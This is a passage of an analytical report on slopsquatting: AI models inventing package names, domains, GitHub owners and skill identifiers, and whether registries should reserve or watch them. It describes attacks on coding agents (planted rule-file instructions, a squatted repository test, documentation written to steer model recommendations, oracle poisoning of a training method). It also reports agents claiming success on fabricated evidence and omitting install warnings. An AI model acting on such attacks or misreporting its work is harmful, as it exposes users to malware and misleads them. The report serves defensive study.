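| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini comes out worst by names and best by answers because it declined almost a third of the questions or gave no usable code.

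Churilov considers the best of these models practically level with GPT-4 Turbo, the best model from 2024, which invented 3.59 percent of its package names, a figure for Python alone. All five newer models did worse than GPT-4 Turbo in Python, but all five did better in JavaScript, where GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 4.00 percent. Neither difference means much, because Churilov took the names from the code itself, while Spracklen and colleagues relied largely on follow-up questions.

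The split between languages matters more to registries than the overall rate, because about three quarters of the different names that the five models invented (1,746 of 2,282) were Python names, which scopes cannot protect.

The best open models now invent package names about as often as commercial models do, and DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, is in the middle of the range. The small models that people run on their own computers still invent names more often. In Python, the small models that Djire and colleagues tested invented 24.7 percent of their package names.

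All these rates also depend on what the researchers ask. Churilov's five models invented between 2 and 3 percent of the package names in their answers to Stack Overflow questions, but about 5 percent when a language model had written the question. *Names Can Hurt* reports that a small Llama model completed all of its ordinary data-engineering tasks without using a suspicious name, but failed on 73 percent of one group of prompts written to provoke invented names. A registry that compiled its list from such prompts would block many names that ordinary users never see.

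### How 127 shared names became 104

Earlier versions of Churilov's study reported 127 names that all five models had invented, and rates between 4.62 and 6.10 percent. The press has repeated these figures, as the Taiwanese news article *幽靈依賴* ("phantom dependencies"; 張, 2026) did in October. Churilov replaced them in November after rechecking every name, and the reasons are useful for anyone who might compile such a list.

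One problem was a simple miscount. The stored data contained 139 shared names, 121 for Python and 18 for npm, instead of 127. Churilov then removed 35 of them:

- 26 were Python module names from correct import lines.
- Five names belonged to packages that already existed when the model gave them. The earlier versions had relied on package lists from 2025, which were out of date.
- One was a fragment of text that the software had mistaken for a package name.
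- For the other three, the registries' records did not settle whether a package had existed at the time.

That leaves the current universal set of 104. For the new count, Churilov checked each name in each registry in two ways, and repeated both checks at least twelve hours later. A name counted as missing only if all four checks failed to find it. For names that did exist, Churilov compared the date of the first upload with the date of the model's answer, so a name registered after the answer still counts as invented.

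The same cleaning reduced the full list from 3,445 candidates to 2,282, so about a third of the original entries were wrong. Most of the errors were scraps of code or names that no registry accepts, which would have done no harm on a blocklist, but 161 were the names of existing packages.

Other studies have had similar trouble. Djire and colleagues calculated that counting modules from Python's standard library as invented packages would have raised their Python rate from 24.7 to 32.3 percent. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four of the names that *Names Can Hurt* flagged as invented and found all four on PyPI. One of them, `tabula`, formats tables as plain text and had its last release in 2012. A different package, `tabula-py`, extracts tables from PDF files.

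A model that recommends `tabula` for PDF files is wrong, but a registry can't fix that error by reserving the name, which has belonged to someone else for at least fourteen years.

### How much a short list would cover

The universal set contains only 104 of the 2,282 invented names, but the models gave those names often. Churilov's figures for the five models add up to 6,363 mentions of invented names, and 2,699 of those were of names in the universal set. A list of these 104 names would therefore cover 42 percent of the mentions. The other 2,178 names averaged fewer than two mentions each, so each further percentage point of coverage would take many more entries.

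This is the best argument in the data for a short list, and it applies almost entirely to Python. The 88 Python names in the universal set came up 28 times each on average. The set also has four npm names in Ember's scope and twelve others, but those twelve had only 61 mentions in total. A name needs at least five mentions to be in the set, one from each model. So the twelve came up about once per model in some 20,000 JavaScript answers, perhaps each in response to a single question, and they hardly count as recurring.

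The size of the set also depends partly on how the test was designed. Another 128 names came from exactly four of the five models, so requiring only four would have more than doubled the list. More questions would probably have added names, and more models would have removed some. A registry making its own list would probably do better to rank names by how often models produce them, and use agreement between models only as supporting evidence.

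Some evidence suggests that a list of reserved names would go out of date, because a company's next model may invent quite different names. When the invented names from any two of the five models were combined, an average of only 22 percent came from both. The two Anthropic models shared about 18 percent, although they were released within a few months of each other. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, from rival companies, shared 34 percent.

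Nobody seems to have compared the names from 2024 with those from 2026 to see how many recur. This would be easy, because Churilov used the same questions as Spracklen and colleagues, who offer their unpublished list to researchers who can prove who they are. A registry could review its list of reserved names once a year if many of the old names turned up again, but it would need a permanent testing programme if few did.

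Churilov excluded agents that can search, and noted that looking packages up could eliminate invented names. But the coding agents in Park's 2025 test still invented some, typically one or two on the hardest tasks.

That test was small, its agents are now more than a year old, and its counts don't show whether different agents invented the same names. Agents that search may still make mistakes, but these could depend on what the search returns and be harder to predict. If so, a list made by questioning models without tools would mainly protect people who copy commands from a chat window. There seems to be no count comparable to Churilov's for agents, or for any model released since March 2026.

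### A disclosure and an accident

In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues told OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral about their results, and all four replied that they would take them into account. On 29 April 2026, Churilov instead sent the list of shared names to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a company that scans packages for malware. Churilov found no suitable way to send it to npm, because npm's security mailbox no longer accepted reports from outsiders and its support site redirected them to a programme that pays people for finding software flaws.

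PyPI did not say which 41 of the Python names were still open to registration. Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names. The press also still repeats the total, 53. Churilov later removed 33 of the Python names without knowing which had been open, so 53 is now only an upper limit for the 104 names in the universal set. PyPI would have to prohibit at most 41 names to block the Python names that are still open.

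The disclosure was supposed to be private, but one day later the full list ended up by mistake in the study's public code repository and in an open archive, where people downloaded it 20 times. Churilov noticed in July and deleted the list from the current files in August, but it remained in the repository's history until 7 November, and somebody else's copy is still online.

Churilov used the mistake to test whether attackers watch for such lists. If they do, they should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones. Churilov wrote down the method before looking at any registrations. The main comparison used names that exactly four of the five models had invented. Among names of similar length and frequency, people had registered none of 87 published names and two of 101 unpublished ones.

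This is weak evidence that publication is safe. Churilov calculates that the test could reliably detect an effect only if publication raised the share of registered names from 1 percent to about 10 percent. The study also could not correct for blocking by PyPI, which may have affected the two groups differently. PyPI had already blocked a large share of the published names before the disclosure and may have blocked more afterwards, but the number of unpublished names it had blocked is unknown.

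### What blocking would have stopped

The same data allow a rough test of reservation. Between the end of April and 7 November 2026, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names. If both registries had blocked all the names at the start of that period, they would have prevented the one known attack and 24 other registrations, 22 of them for packages that nobody has inspected. Blocking the other 2,257 names would have made no visible difference in those six months.

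How bad this trade-off is depends on how many of those 22 packages are malicious. If they all were, the block would have stopped 23 attacks and done almost no harm. Most are probably legitimate, because Churilov searched a public database of malicious packages and found only one of the 25. However, malware in a rarely installed package can go unnoticed for months. Someone could settle most of this by reading the code of the 22 packages.

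The result looks worse for PyPI than for npm. Of the 25 registrations, 22 were on PyPI and three, including the known attack, were on npm. PyPI would have had to prohibit 1,746 names and turn away 22 registrations without stopping any known attack.

The universal set contains the names that attackers could use most widely. Blocking those names alone would have refused only one empty package, but it would also have missed the known attack, which used a name outside the set.

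Six months without an attack doesn't prove that the shared names are safe, though. At most 53 of them were open. If each open name had a 5 percent chance of attracting an attacker in that time, there would still be about a one in fifteen chance of seeing no attacks. The single attack on the longer list is an equally weak basis for an estimate, since the same level of risk could easily have produced none or four.

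Churilov did not count names with a malware history as invented, so they need a separate calculation. The five models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the test. npm already holds 13 of these with its own placeholders, so reserving them would change nothing. The other ten are on PyPI, where the malicious packages are gone. Blocking those ten would not have refused any registration that Churilov found or stopped any known attack.

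| Names blocked from the end of April 2026 | Number of names | Known attacks stopped | Other registrations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| All invented names | 2,282 | 1 | 24, of which 22 uninspected |
| Universal set | 104 | 0 | 1, an empty package |
| Names with a malware history | At least 23, of which npm already held 13 | 0 | None found |

Reservation might not have prevented the past attacks that used these 23 names. The malware may be older than the models that now suggest the names, and the attackers may have chosen them for other reasons, such as their similarity to popular packages. But models still suggest these names, and blocking the ten on PyPI would take very little effort and keep attackers from using them, if PyPI has not blocked them already.

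### Where the malicious packages of 2026 got their names

Supporters of reservation can object that Churilov's data cover only five models and six months. The obvious place to look for more attacks is the large batches of malicious packages that security companies reported in 2026.

The largest of these appeared on npm in early August. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* counted 788 packages, and Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) counted 789. Each package fetched a program that gave the attacker control of the victim's computer. According to Loupia's headline, the packages exploited AI models' hallucinations. If so, the campaign would be by far the largest case of slopsquatting.

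OpenSourceMalware was much less certain in its original report. It wrote that the names "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names", which leaves open whether a model was involved at all. The report gives no example of a model recommending one of the packages. In *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware* (2026), Thailand's national cybersecurity team, ThaiCERT, instead describes the names as imitations of well-known packages.

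Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) suggests that the attacker generated the package names automatically. Many names combined a few recurring terms, such as `bnpl` (usually short for "buy now, pay later"), with other words. Many packages also had version numbers beginning with 35, although new packages normally start near zero.

Such high version numbers are typical of dependency confusion, the attack on companies' private package names, because a badly configured package manager installs a public package over the private one if the public version number is higher. A high number doesn't help an attacker target someone who follows a model's advice, because that person usually doesn't request a particular version, though it might make the package look more established.

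Other details point to private packages. OpenSourceMalware found that the malware contained addresses belonging to two Russian financial companies. It suspects that the campaign grew out of an earlier one called Moika, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as a dependency confusion campaign that put more than 250 packages on npm in the spring. On this evidence, the August names look more like guesses at what a payment company calls its own software than names a chatbot invented.

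A direct test would be to compare the 788 names with names that models invent, or to ask several models for payment software and see whether any of the 788 come up. Nobody appears to have published either test.

The other campaigns have clearer origins. In May, Microsoft (2026) reported 33 npm packages, numbered 100.100.100, that were aimed at companies' private package names. Sonatype's *Inside a 176-Package npm Campaign Built to Beat Your Internal Dependencies* describes the same method on a larger scale, with many packages numbered 99.99.99. Kundu (2026) reports that in August someone published forty packages whose names were misspellings of popular ones such as `axios` and `react`. A list of invented names would have stopped few of these packages, if any.

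Reserving names would not have done much against the large August campaign either, even if some of the names came from a model. The attacker used many throwaway accounts, published only a few packages from each, and could have replaced any blocked name with another combination of words. Sonatype concludes that a blocklist of known names "can help with yesterday's packages", and instead recommends looking at what the code does.

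The evidence of a connection with models is better for `unused-imports`, the malicious package whose name models give in place of `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* reports that people or programs kept installing it even after npm took it over. Registries should reserve names like this. But a person could also forget the prefix, so even here it is hard to say how many installs came from a model's advice.

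Attackers may have better options at present. Eriksen's harmless `react-codeshift` package drew only a few downloads a day. A misspelling of a package that millions of people use could easily attract more, and attackers can find one without testing models. Slopsquatting could quickly become more attractive if more agents install packages without asking anyone. It may also already be more common than it looks, because investigators who find a malicious package rarely check whether models recommend it.

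Attackers can exploit language models without waiting for them to invent a name. 張 describes PromptMink, a campaign that began in September 2025, and links it to a North Korean group. The attackers published working packages, wrote documentation designed to make language models recommend them, and hid the malware in the packages' dependencies. They chose all the names themselves, so no test of which names models invent would have put these on a list of names to reserve.

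## Invented domains, code repositories and agent skills

Reserving package names looks manageable mainly because five models invent about a hundred of the same ones, and a single registry controls each name. Models also invent web domains, code repositories and agent skills, but the lists of these names are either much longer or soon out of date, and in some cases no single body could block a name everywhere.

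In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) sent 439,138 prompts to four GPT and Llama models. They found invented domains and GitHub accounts in the answers for all five programming languages they tested. The models did worst with plugins for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically, where most of the plugins they recommended did not exist.

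### A very long list of domains

Anyone can register an unregistered web domain for a yearly fee. Each ending has its own registry, so the operator of .com has no control over .org. Whoever holds a domain such as example.com also controls every page on it and every subdomain, such as shop.example.com. An invented address under a real company's domain is therefore about as safe from outsiders as an invented package name inside an owned scope.

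The main evidence on invented domains comes from Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026. Unit 42's software gathered information on 913 brands, from banks to betting companies, and wrote 685,339 questions about their websites, such as where to find the billing portal of a postal service's online marketplace. It put the questions to two small, cheap models released in April and June 2025, at three settings for how predictable their output is. The models gave 2.1 million different addresses, of which 37 percent did not exist.

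That percentage is weak evidence about ordinary use. Unit 42 designed the questions to exploit known weaknesses of language models, such as their tendency to accept a false premise. It also left out every answer in which the model gave no address or replied that it didn't know one.

Most of the missing addresses would be useless to an attacker. Unit 42 classifies about half of them as nonexistent pages on real domains and another 39.5 percent as invented subdomains of real domains. Only 10.8 percent, about 87,630 addresses, involve a wholly new domain.

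Yet Unit 42 also reports about 250,000 unregistered domains, which is impossible if only 87,630 addresses contained one. Perhaps many of the addresses it classed as subdomains of real domains belonged to unregistered ones. The published examples from one of its cases have this form. Until Unit 42 explains the difference, a registry can only assume that the list has between tens of thousands and 250,000 names. Even at the lower end, the list would be hundreds of times longer than the universal set of package names, and it comes from only two models.

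Registries might be able to reserve a shorter list. Unit 42 gives priority to domains that both models produced, and to those that a model still produced at its most predictable setting. These would be sensible criteria for choosing the names, but Unit 42 doesn't report how many domains met them.

A reservation would also do nothing about addresses that attackers already own. Security databases listed 13,229 of the addresses in the test, or 0.6 percent, as malicious at the time.

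### Did the attackers ask a model?

Unit 42 put the unregistered domains on a watch list and checked new registrations against it. It reports that it predicted domains 18 to 51 days before attackers registered them, and it describes five such cases, with gaps of 23, 35, 40, 45 and 51 days. In the 51-day case, the models produced a domain resembling a national postal service's on 18 February 2026. Someone registered it on 10 April and used it to offer a malicious Android app.

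These attacks were real, but a match between a prediction and an attacker's choice doesn't show that the attacker used a model. Attackers have long combined brand names with ordinary words, which *ClaimMirage* (2026) calls combosquatting. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (2026) cites a long-term study of it from 2017, years before today's chatbots. Several of Unit 42's cases fit this pattern, with a brand's name followed by "login", "business" or the Spanish word for companies. Someone imitating a bank can think of such a name without help, and a model trained on human writing is likely to generate it too.

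A sixth case supports this explanation. On 1 April 2025, somebody registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates, 11 months before Unit 42's models invented the same name. The newer of the two models was not yet available then. Unit 42 treats the case as historical confirmation that models invent predictable names, but it is at least as good evidence that attackers find the same names by themselves.

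Unit 42's strongest claim is that the attacker in the 23-day case, who built a fake version of a postal service's marketplace with an AI coding assistant, also got the domain from a model's predictions. According to Unit 42, session logs show the attacker using the assistant to copy real shops and write the site's code. Unit 42 may be right about the domain, but nothing it reports from the logs concerns how the attacker chose it.

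The matches may also be coincidental. Attackers constantly register domains that imitate brands, so a watch list of up to 250,000 plausible ones should include some of their choices by chance. Unit 42 could have estimated how many by compiling a second list of equally plausible domains that neither model had produced and counting the malicious registrations on both. In the 35-day case, the domain also had a previous owner, so the model may have learned it from its training data.

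Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, sells web filters and other protection against such domains, and the report ends with a list of its products. That is a good reason for independent replication, especially because Unit 42 has partly hidden the domains' names and outsiders would have to ask for them. The watch list can still be useful, because a filter that recognises a fake bank site on its first day protects customers however the attacker chose the name.

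### Repositories that are newer than the model

A code repository is a project's folder of files and their history. On GitHub, the best-known host, a repository's name combines the owner's account name and the project name. People usually remember only the project name, so when they ask an agent to download a repository, the model has to supply the owner's name.

In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call the abuse of such errors HalluSquatting. They asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the commands to download 15 popular repositories, 100 times each. The models named the wrong owner in 0.9 percent of answers for five projects created between 2013 and 2018, and in 92.4 percent for ten projects from 2025. In 53 of the 60 combinations of model and recent project, the model never gave the right owner.

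The researchers think this is because the recent projects were mostly missing from the models' training data. If so, newer models won't solve the problem, because some projects will always be newer than the model. A registry would have to replace the names on its list as the popular projects changed.

The list could be short. The models gave 1,616 different names for the ten recent projects, but only 18 of the names an outsider could register came from two or more models, about two per project. Many wrong names also follow a pattern simple enough for GitHub's software to predict without querying a model. However, GitHub publishes a new ranking of trending projects every day, so its software would have to keep adding names and releasing old ones. To block these names, GitHub would have to refuse whole accounts, even to people or companies with a good reason to want them.

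Blocking names would also fail to prevent many wrong answers. Of the answers about recent projects, 27 percent named an owner's account that nobody had registered. Most of the other wrong answers named accounts that already belonged to strangers, which GitHub can't reserve.

Searching the web first helps far more. In one agent, Cursor CLI, 93.4 percent of download addresses were right when the agent had searched, and 99.1 percent were wrong when it hadn't. It skipped the search about a third of the time. Whether it searched depended on the model and even on the wording of the request, and no wording was safe with every model. Searching also failed fairly often for one project whose name resembled those of other projects.

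To test the whole attack, the researchers registered one wrong name and put a harmless copy of the real project there. They added hostile instructions only on their own computers. All six coding tools they tested (Cursor, Cursor CLI, Gemini CLI, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Cline) sometimes downloaded the copy, and the attack succeeded in 20 to 65 percent of trials. These figures come from a single project that the researchers picked as a case study.

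### Skills with two names

Spira and colleagues ran a similar test on ClawHub, the main registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. ClawHub has more than 56,000 skills, each with a title for people to read and a unique identifier for installation. The assistants often turned a title into an identifier that nobody had registered.

With one Anthropic model, this happened in 127 of 140 attempts to install 14 skills, and in every attempt for ten of the skills. When the researchers asked four models for one of the most popular skills, the models chose the same wrong identifier in 38 of 40 attempts. Two related assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, made the same kind of mistake.

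The paper's abstract summarises these results as rates of up to 85 percent for repositories and up to 100 percent for skills. SecurityWeek's *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* repeats both figures, which are maximums. The researchers chose the 14 skills because their names had features that had confused assistants in earlier trials, so the rate for an ordinary skill is unknown.

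These errors are easier for a registry to correct than invented package names, because the intended skill is obvious in each case. ClawHub could compare the titles and identifiers in its catalogue, work out the likely mistakes and redirect each one to the right skill. It could repeat this whenever somebody publishes a skill, without waiting for researchers to test the latest models.

Refusing every similar name would be much worse for honest publishers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 408 groups of MCP packages on npm whose names differed only in a standard prefix or suffix. In 80.6 percent of the groups, the packages belonged to different developers. Some may be imitations, but many are probably independent tools for the same service.

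Reserving a name on ClawHub also can't protect users of other registries, where the name may still be free. *Skilldex* (2026) describes several registries that operate side by side, including Anthropic's directory of official skills and the community registry skills.sh, whose installer works with more than 40 agents. Each registry that might host the 219 skill names reported in *Skills That Don't Exist* would therefore have to decide whether to reserve them.

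### The remedies and the replies

Spira and colleagues recommend that developers of agents require a search before any download. Their proposals for GitHub and similar platforms include registering likely wrong names in advance and redirecting them to the real project. They also suggest that a platform could give each repository name to only one owner, either by removing the owner's part of the name or by forbidding others to reuse the project's part.

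The redirect looks promising, but the uniqueness rule would do a lot of damage because programmers routinely copy a GitHub repository into their own account to work on it, and the copy normally keeps its name. Abolishing owners would also turn GitHub into a flat namespace like PyPI's.

Most companies that the researchers contacted replied that the problem was outside the scope of their security programmes:

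- GitHub answered that "creating repositories under available names is expected behavior" and attributed the risk to models and agents.
- Anthropic pointed out that other companies make the agents in the test. It referred the researchers to a separate address for problems with models, which had not answered them.
- OpenAI, Cursor and OpenClaw declined the reports under their programmes' rules.
- xAI told the researchers to write to its safety team instead, which sent a general reply that it was processing such reports.
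- Google opened a bug report and left the decision to its product team.
- Cline promised to consider warnings or other safeguards.
- NanoClaw's developers replied that their software confines an agent to a container, so the damage stays inside.

Only ClawHub mentioned reserving names. It agreed that wrong identifiers were a risk and was considering "reserving high-risk aliases", along with stricter checks on similar names and a required search before installation. It also argued that registering an identifier isn't enough for an attack, because it scans every release. Spira and colleagues doubt that scanning is enough, and cite other researchers who bypassed such scanners or found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub.

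### Scopes that ClawHub did not enforce

A month after that reply, ClawHub had trouble with a simpler kind of reservation, that of its own names. Besides skills, it hosts plugins, whose names can include npm-style scopes. Underhill (2026) reports in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* that the security company Manifold Security found that 557 of ClawHub's 1,508 plugins had a scope. Twenty-three were under the registry's own scopes, `@openclaw` or `@clawhub`, but belonged to unrelated accounts.

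All 23 plugins could run code, though Manifold found nothing malicious in them. VPNCentral's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools* points out that a later update could still have added something harmful. ClawHub's documentation required a scope to match its owner, but according to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*, the registry had not applied this rule to every existing plugin. A plugin name that a model invented under one of these scopes would have looked official, and the scope might not have stopped an attacker from publishing under that name.

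Under the current rules in OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub refuses a plugin whose scope doesn't match the publisher's account, and it keeps each new release out of search and installation until automated checks have finished. A user who asks for a well-known OpenClaw plugin by its short name, without a scope, gets the official one. This is already the kind of redirect that Spira and colleagues propose.

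ClawHub also has a public form for disputes. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* asks claimants for evidence such as control of a web domain, a project's release history or ownership of the same scope on npm. Staff weigh this evidence against existing use, security risk and the effect on users, and can then reserve the name, transfer it, hide the existing content, add a redirect or decline the claim.

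This works well for `@openclaw`, which has an owner outside the registry. Someone claiming an invented name that belongs to nobody would have little of the evidence the form requests. The author of a popular skill might still be able to claim the wrong identifier that assistants use for it, since the form covers skills as well as plugins.

### Watching a list instead of blocking it

The lists below come from different tests, so their lengths give only a rough idea of the work involved.

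| Namespace | Length of the list | How fast it changes | Price of a registration | Who could block a name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages on PyPI and npm | 104 names that five models share | With new models, at an unknown rate | Free | Each registry, for its own packages |
| Web domains | Tens of thousands to 250,000, for 913 brands | With new brands, products and models, at an unknown rate | About $10 a year for a .com | The registry for each ending |
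| GitHub repositories | 18 names shared by at least two models, for ten projects | Daily, with the popular projects | Free | GitHub |
| Skills on ClawHub | No full count; at least one for each of 14 skills | Whenever someone adds or retitles a skill | Free | ClawHub, for its own catalogue |

Blocking seems least suitable for domains. Unit 42 describes five attacks on domains it had predicted, so if the list really has 250,000 names, registries would have had to block about 50,000 names for each attack. To get around the block, the attackers could have added a different word to the brand's name. Buying the domains would cost roughly $2.5 million a year, and the list would keep growing.

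A block would also turn away honest buyers, often including the brands themselves. A bank that opens a service for companies may well want a domain that combines its name with "business". Unit 42 takes a domain off its watch list if the new owner turns out to be harmless, but it doesn't report how often this happened. A registry would need that number to estimate how many honest buyers a block would affect.

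Watching the names avoids this problem because nobody loses a name. When someone registers a domain on the list, the watcher checks who owns it and what is on the site, and adds it to a web filter if it looks malicious. If the watcher flags a site by mistake, the owner loses some visitors until the watcher corrects it. Registration details can also provide clues. Unit 42 linked two fake betting sites because someone had registered both within 18 minutes through the same company.

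The division of work in the domain system also favours watching. A domain registry only assigns the name, and the harmful page is on somebody else's server, so the registry can't inspect an upload as PyPI can. But a browser or a company's network filter can block a domain after someone has bought it, so security companies can protect their customers without asking registries to change their rules.

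In CircleID's *Phantom Squatting*, the computer scientist Nabil Benamar thinks the best approach for now is to monitor invented domains that recur. Benamar relies on Unit 42's findings, so the article adds support for this remedy but no separate evidence that it works.

Watching has to be fast, because in Unit 42's cases attackers put harmful content on their sites within hours of registering them, and an agent could visit before the filter blocks the site. People without such a filter get no protection. An attacker can also show a harmless page to automated visitors, or leave the site harmless until the watcher stops checking. Keeping a domain on the list for some months after it passes the first check would make waiting less attractive to attackers.

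Registries that store the files they distribute could watch for listed names and briefly delay new releases. ClawHub already holds new releases for automated checks, so it could have a person review those with listed names before anyone can install them. PyPI would have to introduce such a delay, but it could then watch more names than it would be willing to block.

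## Whether a reserved name protects the agent that asks for it

Reserving a name keeps an attacker's code away from the agent, but the package the agent requested still doesn't exist. Its next step depends largely on the registry's reply. People who agree that a registry should reserve a name can therefore disagree about whether requests for it should fail or return a harmless package.

### One request and three replies

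The skill files that spread `react-codeshift` told agents to run `npx react-codeshift`. Until January 2026 nobody had registered the name, so npm's registry returned a 404 ("not found") error, and npx displayed it and installed nothing. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes getting the same error in July 2025 from a command in a database library's documentation. That error prompted the search for missing names.

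If npm had prohibited the name, agents would have got the same error. The only difference is that an attacker could not have published a package under that name.

Once Eriksen had claimed the name, the registry returned a package record instead. npx then asks for permission to install, showing the package's name and version but not who published it or when. An agent that agrees gets an empty package, so it still can't do its job and now has to work out why a package that installed without trouble does nothing.

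The last column of the table concerns training methods that use the registry to tell real names from invented ones.

| State of the name | Reply to a lookup | Result of an install | Existence check | Label in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | "Not found" | Error | Fails | Invented |
| Prohibited | "Not found" | Error | Fails | Invented |
| Placeholder that installs | Package record | Success | Passes | Real |
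| Placeholder that refuses to install | Package record | Error with the publisher's message | Passes | Real |
| npm security holding package | Package record with version `0.0.1-security` | Success | Passes | Real |

### What agents do after "not found"

Nobody appears to have tested agents on prohibited names. But an agent can't tell a prohibited name from a free one, so tests with missing packages are a good substitute.

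In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026), researchers planted instructions telling coding agents to use a made-up replacement for `numpy`, Python's main library for numerical work. In 33 runs (38 percent), the agent wrote code to load the made-up package, got an error when it ran the code, and went back to `numpy` without trying to install the missing package. That is about the best possible reaction, but the agent had an obvious alternative in `numpy`, and the error came from Python rather than from a registry.

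Bagmar and Saraf came closest to comparing a missing name with a registered one. They had three models set up projects whose instructions misspelled a package name. In a Rust project, where nobody had registered the misspelling, the build failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 then corrected the name without reasoning about security. In a JavaScript project, where the misspelling was the name of an existing package, the same two models installed it without comment. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised both misspellings. The comparison isn't clean, because the projects also differed in language and misspelled word, but it suggests that the weaker models relied on the build error to notice the misspelling.

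Agents can also misread the error. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) describes two runs in which the open model GPT-OSS-120B had to repair pip on a machine where a hidden setting stopped pip from looking up packages. In one run the agent inspected the settings and fixed the problem, but in the other it blamed an incompatible version of Python and declared the repair complete. pip's message is easy to misread because, when a package doesn't exist, pip reports that it "could not find a version that satisfies the requirement", which sounds as if the package exists in some other version.

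Ignoring errors seems to be common when agents fail. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that 92 percent of successful runs by command-line coding agents responded to at least one error while recovery was still possible, compared with 37 percent of failed runs. In 26 percent of the failed runs, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence. A "not found" error still protects the machine in such a run, because the package manager has installed nothing, but the agent may tell the user that everything went well.

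An agent may also respond by guessing another name. When a small Llama model gave an answer with a suspicious package name, *Names Can Hurt* ran the same prompt again with more random output. Only 28 of the 114 second attempts avoided suspicious names. An agent that reads the registry's error may do better, since the model in these retries was given no explanation of what had gone wrong. If the agent does guess again, the second name may not be reserved. Nobody seems to have counted how often agents stop, search or guess again after a registry's "not found", though the experiment would be easy to run.

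Prohibitions on package names do at least last. One of the missing names in *Names Can Hurt* was `pkg-resources`, a spelling of the module name. Donald Stufft had taken it by early 2017 so that installing it would fail. A model still produced the name in 2026, and the lookup still returned "not found".

### What a placeholder changes

A placeholder removes the error that made those two models correct their spelling. It also passes existence checks, including hooks that block missing packages.

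The placeholder also collects downloads. By January 2026 Eriksen's company, Aikido, had claimed 128 names that appeared in npx commands but belonged to no package. Together they were downloaded 121,539 times in seven months, and three of them accounted for 79 percent of the total. The most popular, `openapi-generator-cli`, had 48,356 downloads. The real tool is `@openapitools/openapi-generator-cli`, so people or programs had probably left out the scope, `@openapitools`. Many of the 128 names look like similar human shortcuts rather than model errors, but placeholders for invented names would collect downloads in the same way.

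Those downloads grew over the period and peaked at 4,236 on 16 January. This may be partly because the commands no longer ended in "not found", so fewer people noticed that the instructions were wrong. Eriksen gives no counts of requests from before the names were claimed, so this is only a guess. A package with 48,000 downloads looks like a working tool to anyone who judges packages by popularity. If lists of packages and copied instructions then mention it, later models may learn the name from them.

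A warning on the package's page does little to prevent this. `pip install` doesn't display that page, so an agent that installs SquatGuard's `mcp-clean` without visiting the page sees only that the installation succeeded. An agent that does visit the page finds the warning next to a signed record of where the files came from, which is normally a good sign.

Messages that appear during an install may not reach the user either. npm prints security warnings after installing a package with known faults. Bagmar and Saraf had two models install 20 such packages each. Claude Opus 4.8 told the user about the warning every time, while GPT-5.5 did so once.

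A placeholder that refuses to install is better, because it produces an error and can name the right package. But it isn't clear that agents would take the advice. In another of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, a program's error message recommended installing an unrelated package, and every combination of model and agent program refused in every run. They were right to refuse, since an attacker could have written the message, but the same caution could lead agents to ignore a genuine correction. The agents in that test were suspicious partly because the project's own files never mentioned the package, so they might respond differently to a message about a package they had requested.

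npm's holding packages have the same weakness as other placeholders that install. According to Durnas, `unused-imports` still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, after npm had replaced the malware. Outdated documentation or other packages that depend on it could explain some of these. The holding package protected all of those users from the malware, but it gave them no error that would lead them to remove the name.

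Placeholders have two advantages. Anyone can publish one without waiting for a registry to act, which is how Eriksen secured `react-codeshift`. They also show how often people request a name. A registry could get the same information from its logs of failed requests, but outsiders can't see those logs.

### Oracle poisoning

Placeholders can also affect how models learn. Adaptive Unlearning, a retraining method, labels names as real or invented by checking them against a saved copy of PyPI's package list, its "oracle". If an attacker registers an invented name, the method labels it as real, which Spracklen and colleagues call oracle poisoning.

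Suppose that a model gives an invented name $y$ with probability $p(y)$. While nobody has registered $y$, training adds the penalty for invented names, with a weight of 1.25. Once the list contains $y$, training adds the penalty for real names, $-\log p(y)$, instead. At the start of training, the two penalties change with $\log p(y)$ as follows:

$$\frac{\partial\,(1.25\,L_{\text{invented}})}{\partial \log p(y)} = 1.25\cdot\frac{\beta}{2} > 0 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{real}}}{\partial \log p(y)} = -1 < 0$$

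Training reduces the penalty, so it lowers $p(y)$ in the first case and raises it in the second. Nothing in the process reveals the mistake, because the method treats an attacker's package the same as a legitimate one.

A harmless placeholder has the same effect, because the method checks only that the name is on PyPI. Passing this check proves little. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers asked for a Python web framework, and training raised the probability of two "valid" package names to near certainty. One of them was `wsgiref`, a module that comes with Python, so nobody needs to install it.

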